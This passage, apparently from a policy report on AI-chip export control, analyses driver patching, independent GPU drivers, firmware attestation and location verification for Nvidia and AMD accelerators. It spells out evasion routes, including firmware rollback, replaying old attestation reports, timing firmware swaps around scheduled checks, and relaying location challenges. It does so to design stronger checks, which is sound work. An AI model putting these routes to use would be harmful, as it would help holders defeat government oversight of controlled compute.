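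A company that alters the driver may also have trouble getting support, since Nvidia's engineers may not be willing to investigate if a training run crashes. The change may breach the company's software licence, a promise to its own customers, or a condition of its export licence. A government that discovered the change could refuse to license the next shipment. Discovery is more likely if a remote verifier can detect altered software, which depends on the evidence it receives from the machine.

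The operator of a smuggled cluster has much less to worry about, because it can't openly ask Nvidia for help and has no export licence to lose. It still needs a driver that works with new AI software, but it can wait until someone patches one.

### A location agent fails the same test

A monitoring program on the host, like the agent in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, fails the test immediately. The GPU would train a model just as fast if the agent had never existed. The operator doesn't even need a patch to stop it. An operator who wants to keep sending reassuring reports can use the same kinds of change that worked on GeForce cards:

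| Change | Effect on a location agent | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The verifier receives nothing | A registry of chips, and a rule that treats silence as a failed check |
| Alter its decision | It reports Osaka whatever it finds | A verifier that works out the location itself from the delay of a signed reply |
| Give it a false identity | A server in Shenzhen reports under the name of one in Osaka | A signature from a key that never leaves the GPU |
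| Hide its environment | It sees a Japanese internet address and Japanese settings | A landmark server that measures the delay and ignores those settings |

The last three defences work because they don't rely on accurate reports from the agent. Suppose a company moves 999 of its 1,000 GPUs from Osaka to Shenzhen. If each GPU has its own secret key, the one left in Osaka can sign a quick reply for itself but not for the other 999.

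A rule that relied on the driver to shut down the GPU after a failed location check would be much weaker. The driver would decide on the host whether to allow work that the GPU could do anyway, as it does with the encoding cap. The operator could patch the driver to skip the shutdown even if the location measurement were perfect.

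## Ask whether the chip works without the vendor's software

Patching Nvidia's driver leaves most of it in place. The holder of an AI accelerator could instead discard the driver and run the GPU with one that never contained a governance check. Whether this removes the check depends on where it was, because "driver" can refer to several separate pieces of software:

| Layer | What it does | Independent replacements on Nvidia GPUs |
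|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Starts the GPU and gives programs access to it | Nouveau, Nova, nvdriver, tinygrad |
| User-space driver | Turns a program's requests into commands for the GPU | NVK, tinygrad |
| Compiler | Translates programs into the GPU's instructions | NVK's compiler |
| Mathematical libraries | Supply fast routines for operations such as matrix multiplication | Modular, tinygrad |
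| Firmware | Manages the GPU from inside | None that the GPU would accept without Nvidia's signature |

A project that replaces one layer of Nvidia's software often keeps the others. Nvidia does this too, and says the same user-space software works with both its open and its proprietary kernel modules.

### The open Linux drivers

Nouveau, the volunteer kernel driver that could not raise the clock speed of several older GPU generations, works with NVK, a user-space driver for Vulkan. Vulkan is a programming interface used mainly for graphics, but it also supports general computation. According to Mesa's *NVK*, the driver supports Maxwell and later GPUs, but adding support for a new generation can take up to a year because the developers need hardware and documentation from Nvidia.

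Blackwell support took less time than that. Ekstrand (2025) told a conference in *Nouveau/NVK Update* that NVK had met the Vulkan 1.4 standard on Blackwell by 1 August 2025, although one of the four main contributors never received a card. The work still depended on Nvidia's help. In *nvk*, Dave Airlie (writing as airlied, 2025) thanked the company for header files that describe how to encode commands for the new hardware.

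Ekstrand put NVK's speed at matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, "within 90%" of Nvidia's driver, presumably meaning about 90% as fast. But NVK doesn't run CUDA programs, so an AI company would need training software written for Vulkan. Ekstrand also said that Nouveau's kernel driver had three developers, none of them full-time, and that "we're barely keeping the lights on".

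Nova is meant to replace Nouveau on GPUs that have a GSP. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers*, it consists of nova-core, which handles the hardware and firmware, and drivers that build on it, such as nova-drm. *Nova Update* (2025), slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, shows the project growing from 387 lines in May to 10,127 in December. By then Nova could start the GSP on Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs, but it did not yet support computation.

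The open-source Nova driver didn't support Hopper and Blackwell until the summer of 2026. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver* covered the twelfth version of the patches in June 2026, and the Chinese outlet 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026) reported in August that the code had been merged. Maldonado's *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (2026) reported in November that part of Nova's support for virtual GPUs would arrive in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. Nova is probably not yet practical for training models. Nvidia's engineers write much of the driver, but anyone can modify its code.

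### A new driver under the old CUDA libraries

The nvdriver project released its first version on 30 November 2026. *Este desarrollador se ha propuesto jubilar los drivers de NVIDIA en Linux* (Delgado, 2026) calls it experimental and names Eric Hartford as its developer. According to OpenNET's *Первый выпуск nvdriver, написанного на Rust драйвера для GPU NVIDIA* (2026), nvdriver replaces Nvidia's main kernel module but runs CUDA, PyTorch and other ordinary AI software unmodified.

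The project lists GPUs from Maxwell to Rubin as supported. The tests that OpenNET describes used the V100, a 2017 data-centre accelerator with no GSP. On a server with eight V100s, the driver passed all 77 tests in a compatibility suite. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) reports that the developer measured the driver's speed at 95% to 123% of that of Nvidia's own driver.

A new kernel driver would not normally make a GPU 23% faster. The likely explanation is that nvdriver also raised the V100's memory clock from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz:

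1,107 / 877.5 ≈ 1.26

A memory test ran 26.8% faster, almost exactly the gain expected from the higher clock. More important for a governance check, replacing the kernel driver reduced speed very little. This makes sense because a kernel driver does little after setting up the work, and Nvidia's libraries still supply the fast routines.

The higher clock is surprising because Nouveau's developers, who lacked Nvidia's signed power-management firmware, could not control clock speeds on this generation. Perhaps nvdriver loads that firmware from Nvidia's driver package, which an owner can download but Nouveau could not redistribute. If it doesn't, code on the host can reach a function that the signature seemed to protect, and Nvidia has reason to find out how.

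The developer also promises to lift restrictions that GeForce owners used to patch one at a time. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) mentions unlimited video encoding, virtualisation and direct communication between GPUs. According to OpenNET, the promise also covers limits on the computing power of Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining cards. Tests on a V100 can't confirm that nvdriver lifts limits on other products.

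Langner (2026) describes the driver *nvdriver* as mainly for AI servers so far, which makes it more relevant to export control than most hobby projects. A location check in Nvidia's kernel module would stop running as soon as a holder switched to nvdriver. A check in the CUDA libraries would remain, because nvdriver needs those libraries, but the holder could patch them separately because they are also files on the host.

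### tinygrad replaces more and runs more slowly

tinygrad is a framework for running neural networks, made by the company Tiny Corp. It has its own drivers and generates its own mathematical routines. Its TinyGPU app lets a Mac use an external graphics card, although, as heise online's *First eGPU drivers for Apple Silicon Macs* notes, only for AI. On Nvidia cards it doesn't replace everything, since the setup described in tinygrad's *TinyGPU* includes Nvidia's compiler.

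In April 2026 the YouTuber Alex Ziskind connected an RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card, to a Mac mini. The card ran a language model with 8 billion parameters at 7.48 tokens (pieces of words) per second. TechSpot reported that established software on the Mac's own GPU was about ten times faster overall. The 5090's memory can deliver 1.8 terabytes per second, but the driver reached only 33 gigabytes per second.

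To produce each token, the GPU has to read nearly all of the model from memory. Dividing 33 by 7.48 gives about 4.4 gigabytes per token, a plausible size for a compressed model of this kind. At full memory speed, the limit would be

1,800 / 4.4 ≈ 410 tokens per second

so the card was working at about 2% of its potential. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX 5090 runs on macOS with new custom driver* blames the routines that tinygrad generates, not the cable. Tiny Corp can improve those routines, and the gap may already be smaller than it was in April.

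The contrast with nvdriver suggests that most of the difficulty in replacing the vendor's software is in the compiler and mathematical libraries. A holder loses little by replacing the kernel driver if they can keep Nvidia's libraries, but may lose most of the accelerator's speed if they have to replace the libraries too.

tinygrad's lists of supported GPUs differ. *TinyGPU* gives Ampere and later, but tinygrad's *Runtimes* names only Ampere and Ada Lovelace. The 5090 test shows that Blackwell gaming cards work. It says nothing about an H100 or a B200.

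### Other libraries and other makers' chips

Large companies have commercial reasons to avoid depending on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Modular, which sells software for running AI models, has written its own routines for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. They cover matrix multiplication and attention, the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. Such routines could replace Nvidia's mathematical libraries, but they still need a driver to start the GPU. Compilers for such routines also usually produce PTX, an intermediate code that Nvidia's software turns into the GPU's final instructions.

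ZLUDA runs existing CUDA programs on AMD GPUs. AMD paid for its development for about two years, according to Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm*. The project later gained and lost another backer, and Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* reports that it is a hobby again. ZLUDA's documentation lists support for Radeon RX 5000 cards and newer, but not for server GPUs.

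ZLUDA could make it easier to switch to another manufacturer's chip with a weaker check, though this matters little for large-scale training until ZLUDA supports server GPUs. It can't remove a check from an Nvidia chip.

### The GPU still wants Nvidia's firmware

An independent driver can omit any check that used to run on the host. But to start a current Nvidia GPU, it has to supply Nvidia's signed firmware, including any checks built into that firmware.

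The evidence that open-source drivers still rely on Nvidia's firmware is strongest for Nouveau and Nova. Phoronix says Nouveau's Hopper and Blackwell support uses the GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs Nvidia's firmware. Courbot's September 2025 patches prepare several of Nvidia's firmware files so that Nova can start the GSP. According to Linux kernel documentation, on Hopper and Blackwell the driver only passes the firmware to the GPU, which verifies it.

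The conclusion is partly an inference for nvdriver and tinygrad, which both list GPUs that have a GSP. Both almost certainly load Nvidia's firmware on Blackwell GPUs, because there is no publicly known way to run those GPUs without it. This is less certain for Ampere, because Nvidia's own proprietary modules can run Ampere GPUs with the GSP firmware turned off, and an independent driver might be able to do the same.

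| Project | GPUs | Published speed against the vendor's software | Does it load Nvidia's GSP firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouveau with NVK | Maxwell and later | About 90% at matrix multiplication | Yes on Ada Lovelace and later; older GPUs can run without it |
| Nova | Turing and later, in stages | No figure for computation | Yes |
| nvdriver | Lists Maxwell to Rubin; tested on V100 | 95% to 123%, helped by a higher memory clock | Almost certainly on Blackwell; the V100 has no GSP |
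| tinygrad on Nvidia | Ampere and later | No direct comparison; about 2% of the memory-speed limit in one test | Almost certainly on Blackwell |
| Modular | Includes Blackwell | No comparable figure | It runs above the driver, which loads the firmware |
| ZLUDA | AMD Radeon RX 5000 and later | No comparable figure | No, because it does not use an Nvidia GPU |

Nvidia could settle the remaining doubt by testing each generation of GPU without GSP-RM. Its engineers could give the GPU a computation from the host and see whether it ran and how fast. If it ran well, anyone with a suitable driver could bypass a check in GSP-RM.

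An independent driver, like a patched one, can load the firmware without forwarding location challenges to it. The firmware check would then matter only if the GSP limited the GPU's work when no valid challenge arrived, or if the verifier's operator acted when no response came back.

Independent drivers could also make rollback more attractive. Nvidia's GSP-RM and kernel modules have to come from the same release, so a holder who goes back to old firmware also needs an old kernel driver. Nvidia's compatibility packages let data-centre GPUs run some newer CUDA versions on older kernel drivers, but not on every old release. An independent driver that connected newer libraries to an old GSP-RM could allow more of these combinations. Version fuses would still block the old firmware, but a designer shouldn't count on holders upgrading because they want newer AI software.

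### AMD publishes more of the stack

AMD develops ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, in the open. AMD's *ROCm 7.13* describes code written directly in public repositories and new support for accelerators in the MI350 data-centre series. A holder who found a governance check in ROCm could delete it from the source and rebuild the rest, without reverse engineering anything. The rebuilt version would keep AMD's own routines and the improved communication between servers described in AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.13.0 release notes*.

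This makes a check on the host even weaker on AMD hardware than on Nvidia's. AMD's GPUs also use firmware, and Linux's shared firmware collection includes AMD files for products up to the company's Instinct data-centre accelerators, according to Phoronix.

Some of AMD's firmware is optional on its gaming cards. tinygrad's *AM Driver* documents a user-space driver for RDNA3 and RDNA4, AMD's recent gaming generations, that works without AMD's kernel driver. It bypasses the MES, a scheduler that normally decides which work the GPU runs next, and sends work straight to the processor that handles compute commands. A governance check in the scheduler's firmware would not affect that work. A check in firmware that AM still needs would be harder to avoid.

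AM doesn't support AMD's Instinct accelerators, so the same route may not exist on an MI350. AMD would have to say which firmware those chips need before they can compute, and which of that firmware the chips verify.

### From one server to a training cluster

The tests above cover individual operations, text generation and a single eight-GPU server. None involved training a large model, which needs many GPUs to exchange results constantly and keep working for weeks.

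In a common form of training, each GPU processes different data and the GPUs then add up their proposed changes to the model. The usual method arranges *N* GPUs in a ring. If the changes take up *S* gigabytes, each GPU sends

2 × (*N* − 1) / *N* × *S*

For eight GPUs and a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, *S* is 16 gigabytes and each GPU sends 28 gigabytes. Sending this takes about 0.06 seconds over an H100's NVLink connections, which carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, and 0.44 seconds over the PCIe connection to the host, which carries about 64 gigabytes per second. If the computation in each step took one second, the slower connection could lengthen training by almost half, though good software hides some of the delay by communicating while the GPU computes.

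An independent stack that can't use NVLink would therefore waste much of an expensive cluster. nvdriver runs NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, without changes, so nobody has to rewrite it. It also lists support for GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without copying it through the host's memory. These features make nvdriver a more serious threat to a host-based check than you might expect from software at version 0.1.0.

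Reliability is harder to demonstrate. Suppose a driver bug crashes each server once every 100 days on average. One test server would have a 74% chance of running for a month without crashing. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 such servers and would see a crash about every two hours. In the usual kind of training, each crash stops the whole job, which must restart from its last saved copy. Nvidia finds such bugs partly because thousands of customers report them, but the operator of a smuggled cluster would have to find them alone.

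### What AI has changed

Writing a kernel driver used to take a team of specialists years. HardverFokusz.hu reports that nvdriver's developer used the AI model Claude to help reverse-engineer calls to Nvidia's driver. The first release of nvdriver could run standard AI software. A little over a year earlier, Ekstrand had described three part-time developers struggling to maintain Nouveau.

An AMD executive similarly used AI to write a Python driver for AMD GPUs, inspired by tinygrad's driver. The new driver can allocate memory, send computations to the GPU and coordinate them. According to a description quoted by 3dtested, it is "not something you'd use long-term", but is useful for diagnosing faults.

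Both projects had a working driver to learn from, which makes the task much easier for an AI model or a person. Anyone who holds an Nvidia accelerator has the same advantage, because Nvidia publishes the source code of its open kernel modules. Researchers also study what Nvidia's closed libraries send to the GPU, as in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026).

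The cost of programmers was probably never the main obstacle for the largest holders. If 10,000 accelerators cost $30,000 each, a team of 20 engineers paid $500,000 each would add about 3% of the hardware bill per year. AI matters more for a smuggler with a few hundred GPUs, who could not have justified such a team but might now need only one or two people.

AI could also help find rare crashes that appear only on large clusters, and a cluster's operator already has the machines to test on. But AI-written driver code does not give the chips' holder Nvidia's signing key.

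## Read the firmware state from a distance

The holder of an accelerator can patch or replace the software on the host, so a remote verifier needs evidence that the host can relay but not alter. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can supply it by hashing their firmware as it loads and later reporting the hashes in a message signed with a key that is never exposed to the host. If Nvidia added a location check in release 7, such a report could show whether a GPU was running release 7 or had been rolled back to release 6.

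### The GPU's keys and certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private identity key into the fuses of each GPU. Nertney writes that the key is part of a 384-bit elliptic-curve pair, and that Nvidia keeps the public key but destroys all its copies of the private one. So someone who later broke into Nvidia's records shouldn't find the private keys.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. It recreates this key at every full reset by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains. In outline,

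*k* = *F*(*s*, *h*)

where *s* is the secret, *h* is the firmware's hash and *F* is a one-way function. The same firmware gives the same key every time. If someone changed the firmware that goes into *h*, the GPU would end up with a different key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the verifier checks that the firmware identifier in this certificate agrees with the report.

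Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's root key | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | The root | The driver |
| Provisioner | The model authority | The driver |
| Device identity | The provisioner | The GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU's identity key | The GPU |

The holder controls the driver, which supplies the certificates, but can't usefully forge them because each needs a signature from the level above. The verifier ignores the root certificate that the driver supplies and uses its own copy, since a false root could make a whole false chain appear valid.

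### A challenge and a signed reply

The GPU and the verifier communicate through the SPDM protocol. Nvidia uses a standard SPDM 1.1 measurement response as its attestation report. The exchange works like this:

1. The verifier picks a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the server.
2. The driver passes the number to the GPU with a request for measurements.
3. The GPU puts the number and the measurements in a report, and signs it with the attestation key.
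4. The driver sends back the report and the certificates.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the random number.
6. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and fetches Nvidia's reference manifest for each.
7. It compares the measurements with those manifests.

The random number shows that the report is recent only if the holder didn't choose it. In Nvidia's published workflow, Nvidia's attestation software generates the number and may run on the holder's own server. A holder who could pick the number could collect a good report on Monday, load older firmware, and submit Monday's report on Friday.

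Nvidia's attestation service wouldn't necessarily detect old evidence. According to Nertney, it stores each number for 24 hours and rejects a second use for the same GPU, but only if the request reaches the same server instance. Old evidence could still pass this check the first time it is submitted. For a governance check, the exporter or government office should therefore issue the number itself and confirm that the same number appears in the result.

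### Comparing 64 measurements with two manifests

Each of the 64 measurement records in a GPU's report has a SHA-384 hash, a size and a label for the type of measurement.

The verifier doesn't compare all 64 measurements. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that a manifest marks each numbered entry as active or inactive. Some measurements may have no single correct value. Nvidia's external root-of-trust chips also return 64 measurements, and Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements* explains that some are reserved and others, such as a serial number, vary by device. A verifier should ignore any that the reference list omits.

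Nvidia generates one manifest when it builds a VBIOS and another when it builds a driver release, and signs both. The two manifests cover different records, and the verifier checks that they don't both have an active entry with the same number. An entry can also list more than one acceptable hash. If *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the GPU's value for record *i* and *G*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of acceptable values, the measurements pass only if

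*m*<sub>*i*</sub> ∈ *G*<sub>*i*</sub> for every active *i*

A real case shows both outcomes. lripoll96 (2026), in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP*, described an H100 in a virtual machine rented from Google. Attestation passed after a full stop and start but failed after a reboot. Record 9 was the only one that failed:

| When | First digits in the manifest | First digits from the GPU | Result |
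|---|---|---|---|
| After a full stop and start | 4b3ed0f8 | 4b3ed0f8 | Match |
| After a reboot | 4b3ed0f8 | c80a9b62 | Mismatch |

The user posted only the failing values. The first row is based on the assumption that the manifest listed only one acceptable hash for this record, in which case the GPU must have reported that hash when it passed.

The signature, random number, certificates and both manifest versions were correct, but one wrong record made the overall result a failure. The same wrong hash appeared on 19 February and 2 March, which suggests a consistent difference in firmware or settings rather than random corruption. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the mismatch as a known issue that Google and Nvidia are working to fix.

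A hash shows that something changed but not what or how much. A single changed setting and a deleted location check would each produce a hash that looks unrelated to the original. The user asked what record 9 measured, and Nvidia has not published the answer. An official with this result could not have told from the hashes whether the GPU had an innocent fault.

The fields for secure boot and debugging were also empty in the result. Software that reads these results should treat an empty field as missing information, not as a pass.

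### Certificate status and Nvidia's verdict

Nvidia may stop trusting a certificate even though its signature is correct, so the verifier checks each certificate's status with an online service, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and each response includes its own random number so that nobody can replay an old one.

If Nvidia learned that someone had copied a GPU's identity key, it could revoke that GPU's certificate. It can also revoke the certificate behind a reference manifest. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that when a manifest is revoked, the driver or VBIOS version is no longer usable and users must switch to another.

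Revoking a manifest could help against rollback on GPUs that customers already own, because a revocation takes effect in the verifier, while raising an anti-rollback fuse requires new firmware on each GPU. The old firmware would still run but would no longer pass attestation, which matters only to a holder who needs to pass.

Without a revocation, old firmware can pass, because the verifier compares it with the manifest for that old version. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows that Nvidia's service still listed a manifest for driver 535.104.05, released in 2023, in April 2025. The listing doesn't prove that the manifest's certificate was still valid, but a verifier should clearly check the version as well as whether the hashes match. The holder can't get around the version check by reporting a newer version number, because the verifier would then fetch the newer manifest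 and find different hashes.

If Nvidia gives "certificate hold" as the reason for a revocation, the result includes a warning. Nvidia mentions these holds in its list of supported firmware combinations, so a hold can affect a version that customers are using.

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service runs all these checks in the cloud. It returns a signed token, a short file of results that an exporter can verify even if the holder passes it on. The token has an expiry time, and its signing certificate lasts only 24 hours. According to Nvidia's documentation, the token includes the GPU's identity, model, firmware versions and security settings, the random number, the status of each certificate chain, an overall result and a separate result for the measurement comparison.

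The overall result can differ from the measurement result because, according to Nertney, the verifier has a policy step in which it can accept a GPU despite a mismatch that is already understood. An official should therefore read both fields and ask Nvidia which exceptions it applies.

The same checks can run outside Nvidia's cloud. A government could run a verifier on its own computers, since the holder could edit one on the holder's server to report a pass. The government's verifier would still need Nvidia's manifests, and probably Nvidia's revocation service. Intel offers a local verifier that fetches manifests and revocation data from Nvidia.

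### What a pass proves

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU reported the expected measurements after it received the verifier's random number. This is strong evidence that the GPU had loaded firmware on Nvidia's lists, if its key was secret and its measuring code was sound.

It doesn't show where the GPU was, since none of the results Nvidia lists is a location. Nvidia says the service collects IP addresses, but the holder can disguise these with a proxy.

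A pass also does not verify the host, even though the results include measurements labelled "driver". In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had changed and rebuilt Nvidia's kernel module was surprised that attestation still passed. The reply explained that Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly, so the measurements would not show whether a location check in the host driver remained.

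A cloud customer can cover this gap with a second attestation from the server's main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the GPU's report together with an Intel processor's signed report on the virtual machine. Google recommends secure boot in the virtual machine so that it loads only signed GPU drivers. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a standard format for the combined result on Microsoft's cloud.

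These methods protect a customer who chose the virtual machine's software. For export control, the government would have to approve the software and require the holder to use it. A supervised cloud company might agree to that, but many AI developers change their software every week, and each change would alter the measurements.

A pass also doesn't show what firmware the chip runs afterwards. The hardware should stop anyone from altering loaded firmware until the next reset, but the holder decides when to reset. If a check took place every day at noon, the holder could load approved firmware at 11:45, pass, and return to the old firmware at 12:15. The attestation key wouldn't reveal this, because the same firmware gives the same key after every reset.

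Unannounced challenges would make this much harder if the GPU had to answer faster than it could restart. Suppose a holder used old firmware for a fraction *f* of the time. The chance of avoiding *n* random challenges would be

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A holder who ran old firmware half the time would have a 50% chance of passing one challenge but less than a 1% chance of passing seven. If the deadline were an hour, the holder could restart the GPU after each challenge arrived, so the number of challenges would make little difference.

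A failed attestation doesn't necessarily stop the GPU. In confidential-computing mode, the driver marks the GPU as ready after attestation, which lets CUDA programs run. Nvidia describes this ready state as the driver's record of whether the system passed. The mark keeps a customer from using a suspicious GPU by accident, but someone who holds an export-controlled GPU also controls its driver and could mark the GPU as ready anyway.

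### Compromises below the code that measures

Each program in the boot chain measures what loads after it. If an attacker takes over an earlier program, that program can load altered firmware and report the hash of the genuine version. The signature will still be valid, because the real GPU made it. Having the GPU measure itself again won't help, since the same compromised program would report the result.

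How much attestation reveals therefore depends on where the attacker got in. The table assumes that the attacker has already found a way past the signature checks where necessary:

| What the attacker does | Does the report expose it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Edits GSP-RM before it loads | Yes, if the earlier code is sound | Its hash no longer matches the driver manifest |
| Edits the FMC, the first replaceable program on the GSP | Yes, if the boot ROM is sound | The GPU derives a different attestation key |
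| Exploits a bug in GSP-RM while it runs | Probably not | The hash still describes the genuine file that loaded |
| Exploits a bug in the FMC after the boot ROM has measured it | Probably not | The attacker controls code that handles later measurements |
| Exploits the boot ROM | No | The attacker can control every later measurement and may reach the secrets behind the keys |

The third row depends on whether GSP-RM can use the attestation key. If it can't, an attacker who took over GSP-RM could switch off a location check but couldn't forge measurements after the next reset. Public sources don't settle whether it can. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites a conference talk that assigns attestation to the FSP, and Nvidia patents that assign it to SEC2, the GPU's security engine. An evaluator should ask Nvidia which processor holds the key on each generation and which firmware can request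 signatures from that processor.

Attestation helps after Nvidia fixes a bug in replaceable firmware, since the fixed version has a new hash that a verifier can require. It doesn't help with a flaw in the boot ROM, because the ROM never changes and a compromised GPU can report the same values as an uncompromised one.

### Which GPUs can attest

Attestation began as part of confidential computing, but most accelerators run in ordinary mode, where coverage is narrower:

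| GPU | Confidential-computing mode | Ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | No documented service |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes, through Fleet Intelligence |

Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes attestation in confidential-computing mode as identical on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, with the same software and results. Nvidia could say whether a firmware update would let Hopper GPUs attest in ordinary mode too.

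A regulator could require Hopper owners to turn on confidential computing, but many would object. The mode needs a compatible Intel or AMD processor. Nertney reported that encryption limited the H100's connection with the host to about 4 gigabytes per second. Its ordinary PCIe connection carries about 64, so transfers could be 16 times slower. Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, so the overall slowdown depends on how often a program exchanges data with the host.

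*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that, until confidential computing works across whole clusters, protected execution on GPUs is better suited to limited tasks on a single GPU than to proving what happened in a large training run. A location check is one such task, because each GPU only has to identify its firmware and sign a number, and the verifier doesn't need to know what the cluster computed.

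### When honest GPUs fail

When Nvidia's diagnostics disable a faulty channel in a Hopper GPU's HBM3 memory, the customer can keep using the GPU normally, but its measurements change.

Several driver releases in the 550 series didn't recognise the new values as legitimate. Nvidia says repaired GPUs might fail attestation with five releases: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Release 550.127.05 fixed the problem. The notice's title gives a range that stops at 550.90.12, so a customer who read only the title could have missed 550.113.

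Nvidia stressed that these failures were not a security vulnerability. But in a governance check, honest owners would have been wrongly accused of tampering. Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 have repaired memory and 5 run altered firmware. If all 105 fail, fewer than 1 in 20 failures involves tampering. These figures are invented, but among reputable companies tampering is probably rarer than ordinary faults.

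Ignoring the failures would be just as bad, because a holder with altered firmware could claim that the GPU's memory had been repaired. The verifier can test that claim with the fixed driver. After the update, a repaired GPU should pass, while one with altered firmware should still fail. This works only if Nvidia has found the cause and published a fix, which it has not yet done for record 9.

The repair case also shows that Nvidia needs to consider attestation whenever it changes its hardware procedures. The engineers who disable a memory channel may not be the ones who maintain the manifests. If governments penalize failed checks, Nvidia should test every approved repair against the manifests before technicians use it.

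### Tying a location reply to the firmware

Attestation identifies a GPU's firmware and a delay measurement limits how far away the GPU can be, but a verifier needs both facts about the same GPU at the same time. The simplest way to get them is to time the attestation. A landmark server would choose a random number, send it to the GPU and time how long the signed report takes to return. One signature would link the GPU's identity and firmware to the reply time.

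The difficulty is that the GPU needs time to produce the report. If *t* is the total time and *p* is the shortest time in which the GPU could prepare its answer, the maximum distance becomes

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

Suppose the reply takes 25 milliseconds and the verifier believes that the GPU needs at least 20 to produce the report. In the remaining 5 milliseconds, light in a vacuum could travel 750 kilometres each way, so the verifier concludes that the GPU is within that distance. If the holder could produce the report in 15 milliseconds, the true limit would be 1,500 kilometres, and a GPU that seemed to be near Tokyo could be in north-eastern China. The verifier could safely subtract no processing time at all, but the resulting limit of 3,750 kilometres would be of little use.

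A faster design would separate the slow report from the timed reply. At startup, GSP-RM would create a new location key pair inside the GPU and put the public key in the signed attestation report. The landmark would then time short replies signed with the private key. The verifier could trust those replies because approved firmware had created and protected the private key. Nvidia's public documentation describes no such function, so this design would need new firmware.

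The design fails if any part of the connection is loose:

| Weak point | What a holder could do |
|---|---|
| The attestation report doesn't include the location key | Attest a GPU in Shenzhen while another device in Osaka answers the timed challenges |
| The host supplies the location key | Keep a copy on a server in Osaka, even though the GPU vouches for the key |
| The location key survives a reset | Attest with approved firmware, then use the key with older firmware |
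| The holder can predict the landmark's numbers | Have a GPU in Shenzhen sign replies in advance and store them in Osaka |

GSP-RM should therefore create the key itself, never release the private half, and keep the key only until the next reset. The verifier should accept a location key only if it comes from a recent attestation.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a check for rented GPUs that offer no attestation. A program on the GPU measures tiny differences in memory delays to fingerprint the chip. Separately, network probes time the server's replies to estimate its location. Putting both results in one file doesn't by itself link the fingerprint to the location. In one test, 168 probes placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre, after the researchers discarded one impossible result.

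The B200 test does not rule out a relay, in which a device near the landmark answers for a GPU somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this, but the fingerprint came from the GPU, while the network probes timed a port on the server. A hash joined the two records, which shows only that nobody edited them later. A server at the claimed site could have answered the probes and forwarded the work to a GPU in another country. The 44-kilometre result is therefore good evidence of the server's location but weaker evidence of the GPU's.

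Even a tight connection would fail if someone extracted a GPU's identity key, because they could use a copy of the key in another country to sign false firmware reports and location replies. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the GPU by physical differences in its hardware instead. The method recognised 24 H200s with 98.8% accuracy from single runs, but each run took about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel have yet to show that nobody could speed it up or simulate it.

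## Set the acceptance rules and plan for a break

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence in an attestation report is good enough and what happens if it isn't. In a security review of Intel's confidential computing, Google advises customers that they can delegate verification to another company but "must ultimately own that decision". For export-controlled GPUs, an exporter might run the verifier while BIS decides about licences. They should agree on the rules before the first GPU fails verification, because after that every change to the rules will help or hurt a particular customer.

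### What the verifier accepts

Nvidia's attestation software lets customers write their own acceptance policy, a short program that examines the results for each device. The example in Nvidia's *Configuring attestation* is too weak for a governance check. It requires every device to be a GPU with a measurement result, but doesn't look at the firmware version. Rego, the language of the policy, also counts any text as true, so the result "fail" would satisfy that line as well as "success" would. An empty list would pass too, because it contains no GPU that breaks the rule. Nvidia's software may catch these cases elsewhere, but a governance policy shouldn't depend on that. It should require:

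- a GPU identity that the registry lists for that customer;
- the random number that the verifier sent;
- the exact result "success" for the measurements;
- driver and VBIOS versions on an approved list;
- a good and recent status for every certificate.

Unlike an anti-rollback fuse, a minimum version set in the verifier applies to every GPU, including those already sold, at its next check, even if the holder never installs new firmware. The verifier's operator can also lower the minimum again if a new release turns out to be faulty.

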